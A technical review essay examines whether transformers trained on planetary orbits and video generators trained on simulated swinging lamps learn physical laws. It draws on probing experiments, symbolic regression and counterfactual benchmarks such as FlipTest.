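Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But their appendix describes a single fine-tuned network, which computes the same function for all five samples. Three of the formulas don't contain the distance. The second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet if its masses are in solar masses, as in the simulation, because m₁ is then at most 0.001. The network's predictions probably had no simple relation to the masses and the distance, and the search found a different accidental fit each time. The network still failed, because the same search recovered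 Newton's law from the oracle's predictions.

The oracle had an unfair advantage, because the network could not have worked out m₁ from the positions. A planet's mass affects the force on it but not its acceleration, which is the force divided by that mass. If the sun hardly moves, a planet 10,000 times heavier than another can therefore follow the same orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the force-strength test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move noticeably. That network did no better on the probe, and its forces gave the formula m₁/e^r. Missing masses also can't explain the poor force directions in our own solar system, since gravity pulls a planet towards the sun whatever its mass.

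### Whether fine-tuning erased the answer

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error on the new examples, so it may ignore or even destroy a representation that would have solved the task. To test this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They froze a trained transformer of the same size and looked for a weighted sum of its activations that gave the force. They tested this readout and several alternatives on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

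| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum of the frozen network's activations | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the sun were harder to recover from the activations, but the mass was not. Internò and colleagues suggest this happened because the original training covered many solar masses, while every sun in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. With so little variety, the network could reduce its error without keeping what it had learned about motion in general.

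Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have already learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues tested networks that forecast a simulated supernova poorly. No weighted sum of their frozen activations had a correlation above about 0.2 with the explosion's internal energy, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the fine-tuning itself taught the network about internal energy.

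The correlation of 0.91 shows that the frozen orbit network held considerable information about the force, but not that the network used it. For a given sun and planet, the strength of the force depends only on the distance, so a network that combines the coordinates in many nonlinear ways might make the force easy to recover by accident. Comparison with an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the correlation comes from learning. Symbolic regression on the readout gave 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the sun's mass. This formula is only partly right, because in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

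The two sets of results are compatible. Vafa and colleagues define their probe as a test of a learning procedure. The network's failure on it shows that this network, with this kind of fine-tuning, does not extend Newton's mechanics to new tasks, but not that it forecast orbits without a world model. A tester could find out whether the forecasts depend on the force by changing the part of the activations that encodes it and checking whether the next predicted position moves accordingly. Internò and colleagues recovered the force from the activations but did not change its encoding.

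### Coordinates as words

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the original training. In their summary for the 2026 ICML conference, they say the remedy is a few general assumptions about the physical world, rather than more data or a larger network. One such assumption is that nearby places should have similar representations.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* divided each axis, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, as a language model does with common words. Each token is represented by a list of numbers that starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

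The network learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers representing its token in the released network. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. If every bin counts equally, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, roughly twice Jupiter's distance from the sun. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

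Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for a world model, since calculating gravity requires accurate distances. But the network predicted positions with errors far smaller than 11 AU, so it must have had better information about them in some other form. They acknowledge that the map might exist in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Using fewer bins improves the map. In smaller experiments on sine waves, with V bins and D training tokens, Liu and colleagues found

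1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But very wide bins make the predictions too coarse.

The other remedy is regression, in which the network receives and outputs coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to errors building up in rollouts. Tokens can remove small errors because each one stands for one of a fixed set of positions, whereas ordinary numbers can drift without limit. Adding noise during training stabilises rollouts, and with the best level of noise, the regression networks beat the token networks at every dataset size. Without noise, the regression networks could do worse than the token networks on large datasets, which were closest to the original experiment.

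### Continuing an ellipse or computing a force

Even with regression and noise, the networks represented the force precisely only when the context length, the number of past positions available for each prediction, was two. Newton's law needs no more than that if the positions are close together in time:

**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − GM Δt² **r**ᵢ/|**r**ᵢ|³.

The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity, and the last bends it towards the sun. For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of Δt = 0.2. If its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), constant velocity would put it next at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

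A network given a long history of positions can predict the same point by continuing the ellipse they trace, without calculating a force. Liu and colleagues tested for both methods by recovering the force and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation from the network's activations.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

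Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. The lower scores are still high because the two descriptions are closely related when the sun is known, since a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its position determines the force. The table therefore shows which quantity each network represents more precisely, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 distinguishes the two methods.

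By this standard, the frozen network of Internò and colleagues looks more like a network that fits ellipses. Its correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, below the 0.9 for the force in Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting networks. The comparison is rough because Internò and colleagues used orbits outside the training range. Still, Internò and colleagues present their result as evidence that the laws of physics were already emerging, while Liu and colleagues interpret a higher score as a sign that the network mainly uses something else.

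Noise affects the formula above more than it affects an ellipse fit. If each position has an independent error of size σ, the formula doubles one error and adds the other, so its prediction has an error of about √(2² + 1²) σ ≈ 2.2σ. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise. Liu and colleagues say this robustness is why the networks with long histories made better forecasts.

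Liu and colleagues compared networks trained with different context lengths. To test a single frozen network, one could give the planet a sudden push after it has followed the circular orbit above for dozens of steps, raising its speed from 1 to 1.2. Under Newton's law, the planet would move onto an ellipse and be 2.57 units from the sun about 37 steps later. A network that continued the old circle would keep it at a distance of 1. The new orbit is within the range of shapes and sizes in Liu and colleagues' training data, so an unfamiliar ellipse would not by itself explain a wrong forecast.

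The tester would have to show the network several positions after the push, because the push moves the first one by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 units, which could also be a measurement error. If it is an error, continuing the old circle is correct. The noise that worked best in Liu and colleagues' training had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, so discounting a shift of 0.04 is reasonable for a network trained with it, just as a Kalman filter gives less weight to noisy readings. The noise that stabilises rollouts may therefore also lead a network to rely on its long history.

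Shortening the history to two positions would not have fixed the original network. It works for Liu and colleagues because all their orbits have the same sun and the same time step. In the earlier data, the suns' masses differ by up to a factor of ten, and two positions aren't enough to determine the mass. Three positions are enough in principle, because they show how sharply the path bends. But in one week the Earth's path bends by only about 0.015 AU, roughly the width of one bin, so a network that receives binned positions needs many of them to estimate the sun's mass. For such data, a long history is useful even to a network that calculates forces.

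### Adding physics to the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and the long history but also trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, position and velocity and stays constant along an orbit. In five pairs of training runs, this additional task reduced the average mean squared error of the rollouts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in every pair. When the networks also received the velocities and masses as inputs, the average error was 0.23 AU² without the task and 0.14 AU² with it, and the task helped in only three of the five pairs. Much of the original benefit may therefore have come from information about velocity and mass that the network trained without the task lacked.

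Another version of the network predicted how far each planet moved relative to its star. Christou and colleagues also trained it to predict how its activations would change as the planet moved. In three runs, this extra training reduced the average position error from 0.20 to 0.14 AU², but the angular momentum, which should have stayed constant, drifted more than before.

The same version did better when Christou and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. They scored predictions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. If every prediction were equally far off, these averages would correspond to errors of about 57 and 70 degrees. Both errors are large, given that the force points straight at the star and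 the star's position is part of the input. The comparison also rests on a single original training run for each version.

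## A lamp shaken by an earthquake, with image and stated length in conflict

A hanging lamp swings at a rate that depends on its length. A video generator could take that length from a picture of the lamp or from a number supplied with the picture. When the two agree, it is impossible to tell from its videos which one it uses. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *PhysResponse*, made the two conflict. They fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on simulated videos of lamps in earthquakes. The training rewarded only matching the videos and included no law of motion.

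### The simulated lamp

The simulator treats the lamp and its rod as one rigid body hanging from a moving pivot. Its angle θ from the vertical obeys

d²θ/dt² + 2ζω dθ/dt + ω² sin θ = −(1/L)(d²u/dt²) cos θ.

Here u is the horizontal position of the support, so d²u/dt² is the acceleration the earthquake gives it. L is the equivalent length, the length of an ideal pendulum, with all its mass at one point, that would swing at the same rate. For a uniform rod hanging from one end, L is two thirds of the rod's length. The natural frequency ω is given by ω² = g/L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The damping ratio ζ, here 0.005, determines how quickly the swing dies away.

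If L is 1 m, a small swing back and forth takes 2.0 seconds. Damping is light, so the swings take about a minute to shrink to a third of their size. The lamp's motion at any moment therefore depends heavily on its earlier motion, and little of it can be inferred from two seconds of shaking.

Each generator received a first frame, the motion of the support, the equivalent length and the length of the rod. The support's motion came both as a video of the ceiling without the lamp and as 120 readings per second. The generator produced 12 seconds of video in six 2-second windows. From the second window on, it also received the last 2 seconds of its own output as its history.

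Li and colleagues trained their generators on 5,206 videos, each showing one lamp from the side against a black background. The lamps had eight shapes and five equivalent lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 m. They froze the generators' original weights and trained small additions to them. The generators are diffusion models, like those of Kang and colleagues, and the training penalised their squared error.

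The model used only two noise-removal steps per window, which gives an output close to the average of all videos compatible with the input. This works well for the lamp because the picture, the shaking and the history almost fully determine the video. The method might do much worse in a scene with several possible outcomes, because an average would blur them together.

Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, possibly in part because the style of the pictures was unfamiliar. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave unadapted generators more ordinary pictures of two pendulums with different lengths and checked whether the periods fitted the lengths. On a 100-point scale that also counts visual consistency, the Wan model that the lamp study later adapted scored 67 and HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 16. The lamp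 results are therefore evidence of what pretrained generators can learn from a few thousand simulated videos, and only indirectly of what they had learned before.

After the training, Wan's average horizontal error on 400 unseen cases was 18.7 mm, less than the width of one pixel. These cases included new earthquakes, lengths and objects, such as a birdcage. Four other generators (Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos and Kandinsky) had errors of 22 to 26 mm, and SANA had an error of 62 mm.

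### Changing the earthquake after six seconds

A generator could achieve a low error by matching an earthquake to a similar one from training and replaying the lamp's motion. To test this, Li and colleagues took 24 unseen cases and, from 6 seconds onwards, halved the shaking, stopped it or replaced it with different shaking. This gave 63 altered runs. Each is identical to the original for the first 6 seconds, so a generator that was replaying a video would carry on as if the shaking had not changed.

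They compared the change in the generated motion with the change that the equation predicts:

N = RMS(generated change − true change) / RMS(true change).

RMS (root mean square) measures average size. Each change is the difference in the lamp's position, relative to its support, between the altered and original runs. N is 0 for a perfect response and 1 for a lamp fixed rigidly to the ceiling. A run that ignores the alteration scores above 0.74 in every case. The researchers counted a run as accurate if N was below 0.5 and the generated change was positively correlated with the true one. Wan passed in 60 of the 63 runs, SANA in 27, and the other four in 53 to 63.

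Stopping the shaking is a particularly useful alteration because the lamp should keep swinging. A generator that had learned only that lamps move when ceilings move would stop the lamp too. In all six generators, the swing instead shrank by 2% to 6% every 2 seconds, compared with 3% for the true lamp.

The alterations rule out replay, but a generator that had learned a simplified law accurate only for small swings would probably also pass, because most swings in an earthquake are small.

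### Resonance, the arc and the slowing of wide swings

Li and colleagues therefore tested three features of the motion, each of which requires a more complete law than the one before.

The simplified law for small swings is enough for resonance. Suppose the ceiling shakes steadily at r times the lamp's natural frequency. If damping is negligible and we follow a point at distance L below the pivot, the lamp moves

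1/(1 − r²)

times as far as the ceiling. Under slow shaking, with r = 0.1, it moves almost exactly with the ceiling. With r = 2, it moves a third as far in the opposite direction. Near r = 1 the swing becomes very large. All six generators reproduced this pattern, and at resonance their response was within 6% of the true one.

The rod adds a geometric constraint. It keeps the lamp on an arc, so a lamp that swings sideways by x must also rise by

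z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/(2D),

where D is the distance from the pivot. For a 1 m rod, a sideways swing of 10 cm lifts the lamp by only 5 mm, a quarter of a pixel. The earthquake moves the support only horizontally, so no input specifies this rise. The generated lamps nevertheless rose at both ends of the swing, with almost perfect timing. Five generators also got the height roughly right. SANA's lamps strayed too far from the arc.

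Wide swings are also slower than narrow ones. Gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to sin θ, which grows more slowly than θ itself, so the pull at large angles is weaker than the simplified law assumes. For a swing that reaches an angle θ₀, in radians, the period is approximately

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16),

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. Going from 10° to 60° lengthens the period by 7.1%, or from 2.01 to 2.15 seconds for a lamp with an equivalent length of 1 m.

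To measure this slowing, the researchers kept the ceiling still and released the lamp from angles of up to 60°. When the generators received 2 seconds of a true swing as their history, five of them slowed at both 45° and 60°, with median slowing between 60% and 132% of the true amount. SANA passed only at 45°. The criterion is lenient, since a generator passes if its period is closer to the true one than to that of a pendulum that never slows.

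The training videos contained very little of this effect. Over 2-second windows, the rise along the arc was 5.8% of the swing's squared displacement, and the correction for wide swings was 0.74%. Because training minimised squared error, a generator could have ignored the correction with almost no increase in its training error. Ignoring it would also barely change an overall accuracy score.

The figure of 0.74% understates the effect, however, because it compares squared quantities. The correction itself was about 9% as large as the swing (√0.0074 ≈ 0.09). Most of it came from the 1% of windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°, or about 300 examples if each video counts as six windows. The generators may have learned the slowing from these examples instead of extending a law they had learned from small swings. Two networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on the same videos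 also reproduced the slowing correctly when given a history, so the lamp videos alone were enough for a network to learn it.

### The stated length against the picture

In the training videos, every lamp came with its correct lengths, so the generators could learn to take the period from the numbers, the picture or both. Li and colleagues separated the two sources by supplying false numbers. They then fitted the equation of motion to the generated swing and recorded the best-fitting equivalent length.

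When they switched the stated lengths for one lamp from short to long, the period implied by the numbers rose by 17%. The period of Wan's lamp changed by a median of 0.31%. If Wan had relied only on the picture, the switch would have changed nothing, and if it had relied only on the numbers, the change would have been 17%. The weight on the stated length is therefore

w = (0.31 − 0)/(17 − 0) ≈ 0.02.

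This result is calculated from the reported figures and is not given in the paper. The calculation applies the input-weight formula to two parts of the input, the stated length and the image, instead of to the input and the learned dynamics.

The low weight alone does not prove that Wan used the picture, because a generator that gave every lamp the same period would also ignore the stated length. To rule this out, the researchers stated a length of 1.134 m for every lamp while the true equivalent lengths ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 m, corresponding to periods from about 1.7 to 2.7 seconds. Across the six generators, the correlation between fitted and true lengths was between 0.90 and 0.99.

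They also gave the false lengths to the equation of motion, which has no access to the picture. With the true length, the equation's average error was 11.5 mm, because it received only 24 readings of the support's motion per second. With a false length, its error rose to between 175 and 214 mm. Wan, which could get the length from the picture, had an error of 38 to 39 mm with the same false lengths.

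Following the picture was also sensible, because misjudging a 1 m length by one pixel changes the period by only about 1%. But the generators could not have learned which source was more reliable, since the two never disagreed in training. The weight of 0.02 therefore shows that Wan gets the length from the picture, but it isn't evidence that Wan learned to treat the stated length as less reliable.

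Wan may also not have used the stated length because of how the network received it. For each step of the compressed video, Wan received 40 numbers describing the shaking and two giving the lengths. A small added network combined all 42 into one signal and applied it equally to every part of the picture. This network's output weights started at zero, so the numbers had no effect until the generators learned to use them, and the picture already contained the length.

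Another conflict in the same study shows that how a model receives an input can matter. All the training videos had the support in the centre. When the researchers moved it 750 mm to one side, Wan and Kandinsky placed the lamp correctly, but the other four models put it too close to the centre, by medians of 75 to 288 mm. These errors correspond to input weights of 0.90 to 0.62, taking the centre as the output implied by training. Hunyuan had received the video of the support through an added connection. When it received the same video through one of its original input channels, the lamp followed the shift.

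### Several lamps and unfamiliar lengths

The image matters even more in a scene with several lamps. Li and colleagues hung two or three objects of unfamiliar shapes from one support, each with a different equivalent length, but stated only one pair of lengths. Each object swung at its own rate, whereas a generator that used the stated lengths would have swung them all at the same rate. Over 120 objects, the fitted lengths from Wan, Helios and Hunyuan correlated with the true lengths at 0.92 to 0.96.

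To control such objects by numbers, the generator must match each number to the right object. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation*, make this possible by linking each object's mass, friction and applied force to its outline in the first frame.

The generators also extrapolated beyond the lengths in the training videos. The shortest and longest test lamps had equivalent lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 m, while training covered 0.81 to 1.51 m. The fitted lengths fell outside the training range, on the correct side, in all 36 fits for Wan, Hunyuan and Helios and in at least 33 for Cosmos. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. Under the case-based generalization that Kang and colleagues proposed for their rolling balls, the fitted lengths would have been at the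 edge of the training range.

Pretraining seems to account for much of the difference. The two networks trained from scratch had about half of Wan's error on the 120 lamps used to check the training, but their fitted lengths fell outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of the 36 fits. When a scene contained three objects, both networks merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp is in every training video.

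Wan also animated a photograph of a real lamp without further training. Under six unseen earthquakes, the animated lamp's swings corresponded to equivalent pendulum lengths of 1.44 to 1.63 m, compared with 1.41 to 1.57 m from the real lamp's geometry. This test checks only the timing of the swings, because nobody filmed the real lamp under the same shaking.

### Quantities that the picture cannot show

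The lamp generators could ignore the stated length because the image already showed it. A single frame usually doesn't show the strength of gravity or the viscosity of a liquid, so a generator that ignores those stated values can't get them accurately from the image.

General-purpose generators still often ignore such values. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) paired pictures of robots at work with descriptions that contradicted what the pictures suggested. One picture showed an ordinary teapot, and the text described the tea as being as thick as molasses. All four generators showed it pouring like a thin liquid. Across all the scenes, people rated 47 of 119 videos as physically plausible, but 34 of those did not follow the stated property. One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34. Many of its videos were plausible because the robots hardly moved.

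Random noise may determine the motion if neither the text nor the picture does. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted the generator CogVideoX for a falling ball under five values of gravity between 5 and 15 m/s². With one random seed, the number that fixes the generator's initial noise, the ball fell at about 11.4 m/s² whichever value was requested, and with another it fell at about 7.1 m/s². Averaging over many seeds would hide this pattern. Khanbayov and Kurban caution that most of their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a weak response to the text.

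Training can make generators use stated values. In *PhysResponse*, Li and colleagues trained a smaller Wan model on simulated scenes with many different values of gravity, friction and initial speed, and added a component that encodes these numbers. On types of interaction not covered by this training, the error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%, and the error in gravity from 140% to between 40% and 69%. The gravity error is still large, but both results suggest that the lamp generators might have learned to use the stated length if their training had required it. One could test this with lamps that look identical but contain hidden weights, so that only the stated number reveals the equivalent length.

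### What the earlier frames supply

Even with the right length, a generator needs the lamp's position and velocity to continue a swing, and a single frame shows only the position. When the lamp researchers released the lamp from 10° or 20° and gave the generators one frame, all six made it swing in at least 78 of 80 trials. At 60°, the lamp stayed frozen in mid-air in all 40 trials with Hunyuan and Helios. Only Wan reproduced the slowing of wide swings from a single frame, in three of four sets of trials with different random seeds. This difference between the models comes from one group's preprint and needs independent confirmation, though Li and colleagues trained Wan a second time and got similar results.

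After 2 seconds of true history, Hunyuan's lamp also swung from 60°, and its period lengthened correctly. But 2 seconds contain about one complete swing, so a generator could copy the period from the history. The researchers therefore replaced the history with the swing of an artificial pendulum that never slows, ending in the same frame. The share of the true slowing that the generators reproduced fell by only 2 to 20 percentage points, whereas complete copying would have removed the slowing, and this effect faded within 6 seconds. The period therefore came mostly from the learned dynamics, while the history supplied the starting position and velocity.

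In the earthquake scenes, the researchers altered the history in several ways:

| History supplied to each window | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| True frames instead of the generator's own | Falls by 61% to 76% after the first 2 seconds |
| True frames, delayed by two frames | Higher than with the generator's own frames, for five of the six |
| The last true frame, repeated | About ten times as high as with true frames |
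| The generator's own swing, redrawn as clean pictures | Almost no change |

Even a perfect simulator would make errors when given the delayed or repeated frames, so these errors are not signs of poor dynamics. Two frames last 83 milliseconds, or about 4% of the lamp's 2-second period. A perfect simulator that started from the delayed history would therefore be 15° out of phase, which gives an error of about 26% of the swing's amplitude. A repeated frame would mislead it by implying that the lamp has no velocity. We would expect these results if the generators take the lamp's state from their history and apply learned dynamics to it.

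Redrawing the pictures made little difference because it left the lamp in the same wrong place, so blurred or distorted images were not the main problem in long rollouts. Each window started with the error from the previous one and added a similar error, including a slight delay, so the total grew almost in proportion to the number of windows. After six windows, proportional growth gives six times a single window's error, while independent random errors would have given about 2.4 times.

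The swing also died away faster when the researchers shortened each step by keeping fewer new frames from each window before starting the next. For Wan, this as much as doubled the damping. Wide swings still slowed correctly. Ordinary numerical simulations have the same weakness, since their damping can depend on the size of the time step.

### A missing law or a wrong state

Li and colleagues conclude that a generator may produce a wrong video because it has the wrong state, not because it hasn't learned the law. They distinguish three abilities that can fail separately: reproducing the law, inferring the state from the picture, and passing that state from one window to the next. Hunyuan's frozen lamp is their main example, because the same weights produced a correct swing once the history showed the motion.

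A generator can also apply the right pendulum law with the wrong length. When the researchers removed some of the added components from a version of Wan, its error rose to 4.5 times the original, mostly because its lamps swung as if they were 10% shorter. It still reproduced resonance, the arc and the slowing of wide swings.

But the frozen lamp has another possible explanation. Every training video began with a lamp at rest, so the generators only had to start from a single frame when the lamp was hanging still. Hunyuan may have learned to keep objects still at the start unless the support moves, and to apply the law of the pendulum only when it has earlier frames to work from. It would then have inferred the angle of 60° correctly but applied the wrong rule. The further training did give Hunyuan a general tendency towards stillness. On a standard set of unrelated pictures, most of the videos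 that had contained motion before this training were still after it.

The generated videos cannot show which explanation is right, but the network's activations might. If they encode the correct angle while the lamp stays frozen, the network has read the position correctly and the fault is in the rule. As with the orbit networks, this test needs untrained networks for comparison. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026), the internal states of three networks trained on pendulum videos contained a quantity that correlated with the pendulum's energy at about 0.97. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, so even a fairly high value can arise without learning.

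A wrong state does not seem to explain the errors in sudden impacts. Li and colleagues trained one version of Wan on lamps, double pendulums and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. Whenever the block strikes the floor, it should abruptly lose some of its rotational speed. In the generated videos, this loss was only 31% of the true value. The generator's compression did not cause the shortfall, because true videos still showed the full loss after being compressed and restored. Supplying the true history reduced the block's overall error by about a fifth, but the loss of speed was still less than half the true value. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are too brief for the generator to learn well, whereas the slowing of a wide swing affects every cycle.

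## Near-identical scenes with opposite outcomes

After training on a few thousand simulated videos, the lamp generators could infer a lamp's length from its picture. Luo and colleagues asked whether video generators without such training can infer from a picture the quantity that determines what happens next. Their benchmark, FlipTest, changes a scene just enough to reverse its outcome. For example, a box at the edge of a table falls if its centre of mass is past the edge and otherwise stays put. Two pictures with the centre of mass just on either side of the edge look almost the same, but a generator that infers the position and applies the right law will show the box staying in one video and falling in the other.

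### Pairs, control steps and sweeps

Each simulated scene has a margin m, which measures how far the scene is from the boundary between the two outcomes and on which side. For the box, m is how far its centre of mass is past the edge. For a ball resting on the mouth of a pipe, m is the pipe's inner radius minus the ball's radius. An event, such as the box falling or the ball dropping through, happens if m is positive but not if m is negative.

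The simplest level of the test uses 300 pairs of scenes with opposite outcomes. In 150 pairs, the scenes are simulated and have margins of −δ and +δ, where δ ranges from 0.8 to 4.5 cm for the box. The other 150 pairs show everyday scenes. Only 59 of their 300 frames come from real footage, and the rest are edited photographs or synthetic stills. A generator solves a pair only if both of its videos show the correct outcome.

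A generator could pass some pairs by changing its output whenever anything in the picture moves. The next level therefore adds control steps. Each group has four equally spaced scenes, with margins −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. All three steps between neighbours move the object equally far, but only the middle one crosses the boundary. The flip rate is the share of steps at which the predicted outcome changes, and

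selective sensitivity = crossing flip rate − same-side flip rate,

where the same-side rate is the average for the two outer steps. A model that always predicts the same outcome scores zero. So does one that guesses at random, because its guesses change equally often on every step.

Luo and colleagues also gave these pictures to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. Its answer changed on 61% of the crossing steps and 15% of the same-side steps, so its selective sensitivity was 61 − 15 = 46 percentage points (95% confidence interval 36 to 56).

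A low score can also come from a misplaced boundary. Suppose a model responds precisely to the box's position but always switches from "stays" to "falls" between −3δ and −δ. Its prediction never flips on the crossing step but always flips on one of the two outer steps, so it scores −50 points. Dense sweeps, the strictest level, can detect this because each sweep places an object at 30 positions, most of them close to the boundary, and shows where the predicted outcome changes.

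### Worse than guessing

Luo and colleagues tested 11 video generators. The best, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% (8 of 150) of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. Tossing a coin for each frame would solve 25%. No generator did better on the simulated pairs, and none solved any pair with the simulated box.

The generators scored below chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both frames, so one of the two was wrong. If a model shows the event with probability p regardless of the frame, it solves a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% for p = 0.5, 9% for p = 0.9, and zero for p = 1. When both videos in a pair had a clear outcome, it was the same outcome in 89% of the simulated pairs and 72% of the real ones.

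The remaining pairs better indicate whether the generators used the picture at all. Across all 11 models combined, the generators showed opposite outcomes the right way round in 307 real pairs and the wrong way round in 55. For simulated pairs, the counts were 60 and 42, which is not far from an even split. The generators therefore got some useful information from the real scenes. Luo and colleagues suggest it came from familiar visual cues, such as a cup that obviously overhangs a table, which the simulated pairs were designed to exclude.

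The control steps and sweeps gave the same result. Selective sensitivity ranged from −7 to +7 points, and every model's confidence interval included zero. In the sweeps, three video generators and an image generator showed the event at most 6 points more often past the boundary than before it. Their responses were flat even at the ends of the range, so a misplaced boundary cannot explain the failure. The differences for the two vision-language models were 58 and 62 points.

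### Reading the picture and drawing the outcome

To find out where the generators fail, Luo and colleagues gave the same pictures to systems that don't have to generate a video. They tested Gemini 4 Argon in three ways: it answered directly, wrote code to measure the picture before answering, or rebuilt the measured scene in a physics simulator.

| System | Real pairs solved | Sweep frames correct |
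|---|---|---|
| Coin tossing | 25% | 50% |
| Best video generator | 31.3% | not reported |
| Best video generator, with the outcome stated in the prompt | 86.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering directly | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring with code | 93.3% | over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring and simulating | over 91% | over 98% |

The pictures contained the necessary information. When Gemini 4 Argon answered directly, it was right on only 38% of the frames closest to the boundary, and its errors within each task all went the same way. For example, it said that 42 resting blocks would slide. Measuring the scene removed almost all of these errors. Running the simulation after that changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so applying the law of motion was easy once the measurements were made.

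Stating the correct outcome in the prompt raised the best generator's average from 18.3% to 73.7%. Even then, it solved only 60.7% of the simulated pairs, so it also has trouble drawing the outcome. Luo and colleagues conclude that the generators fail mainly at reading the state. Their results show that the generators can often draw the right outcome but don't choose it based on the picture. The results don't show whether the decisive position is missing from a generator's activations or is present but doesn't affect the video. Recovering the position from the activations, and then changing it, could distinguish these possibilities.

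It would also help to test prompts that describe the wrong outcome. If a generator made a well-supported box fall because the prompt described it falling, the high score would mean that the text determined the outcome and the picture hardly mattered.

### Could the scoring explain the failure?

Two vision-language models judged what happened in each video. They agreed on 85.8% of the videos, and one matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 600. With this much error, the judgments can't support a close ranking of the generators, but the error is far too small to explain the gap between 31% and 93% on real pairs.

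The strict scoring rule counts an unclear video or a disagreement between the judges as wrong. By the published counts, 42% of the simulated pairs failed for this reason alone, but leaving them out raises the share solved across all models only from 3.6% to 6.3%. Scoring was more lenient when the prompt stated the outcome, because only one judge scored those videos. For the best generator, using one judge instead of two would have raised the original score on real pairs from 31.3% to 34.7%, so the more lenient scoring explains little of the improvement from stating the outcome.

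Each generator produced only one video per frame, although its output can vary between attempts. If a generator made the box fall in 40% of videos just before the boundary and 60% just after, a single pair could not reveal the difference, but over many pairs the generator would solve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The averages therefore rule out this much sensitivity in the simulated scenes. A slight response combined with a strong bias toward one outcome would be harder to detect. A generator that made the box fall in 90% of videos just before the boundary and 95% just after would solve 9.5% of pairs, compared with 9% if the rate were 90% on both sides.

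The generators also had no training on FlipTest's simulated scenes, so their scores measure how they perform without adaptation. Some of their videos showed objects duplicating or flying into the air. Luo and colleagues propose training a model on their own pairs so that it learns to distinguish similar scenes with different futures.

### Changing gravity, friction and speed

FlipTest changes a quantity that the picture shows. In *PhysResponse*, Li and colleagues instead changed quantities that a single picture does not show, and stated them in the prompt. They varied friction, initial speed, and gravity, with gravity ranging from 1.62 m/s², as on the Moon, to 24 m/s². Their scenes involve several objects. In one, a book slides into a can and tips it onto a shelf only if the book is moving fast enough.

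Li and colleagues measured gravity, which barely followed the request, and also selected 51 pairs of conditions that lead to opposite outcomes in the simulator. MiniMax-H3 showed the correct outcome for about two thirds of the individual conditions near a boundary, but got both outcomes right in only 19% to 23% of the pairs that could be scored. The best generator, a version of Wan 2.2, reached 31% and 42% with two styles of prompt that both described the expected outcome. When the prompts gave the physical values without these descriptions, no generator exceeded 12%, so the wording seems to have affected the generated outcome more than the numbers did.

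A correct outcome was also weak evidence of correct physics, because a can may fall onto the shelf under many different values of gravity. In 929 of 2,385 comparisons, the generated motion had the right outcome despite a large error in gravity. Only 48 had a small one and the wrong outcome.

These estimates of gravity depend on assumptions about other properties of the scene. A book sliding on a level table decelerates at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so halving gravity and doubling μ would produce the same motion. Li and colleagues assume the requested friction when they estimate gravity, so a generator that applied the right gravity with the wrong friction would appear to have the wrong gravity. This problem doesn't arise for free fall.

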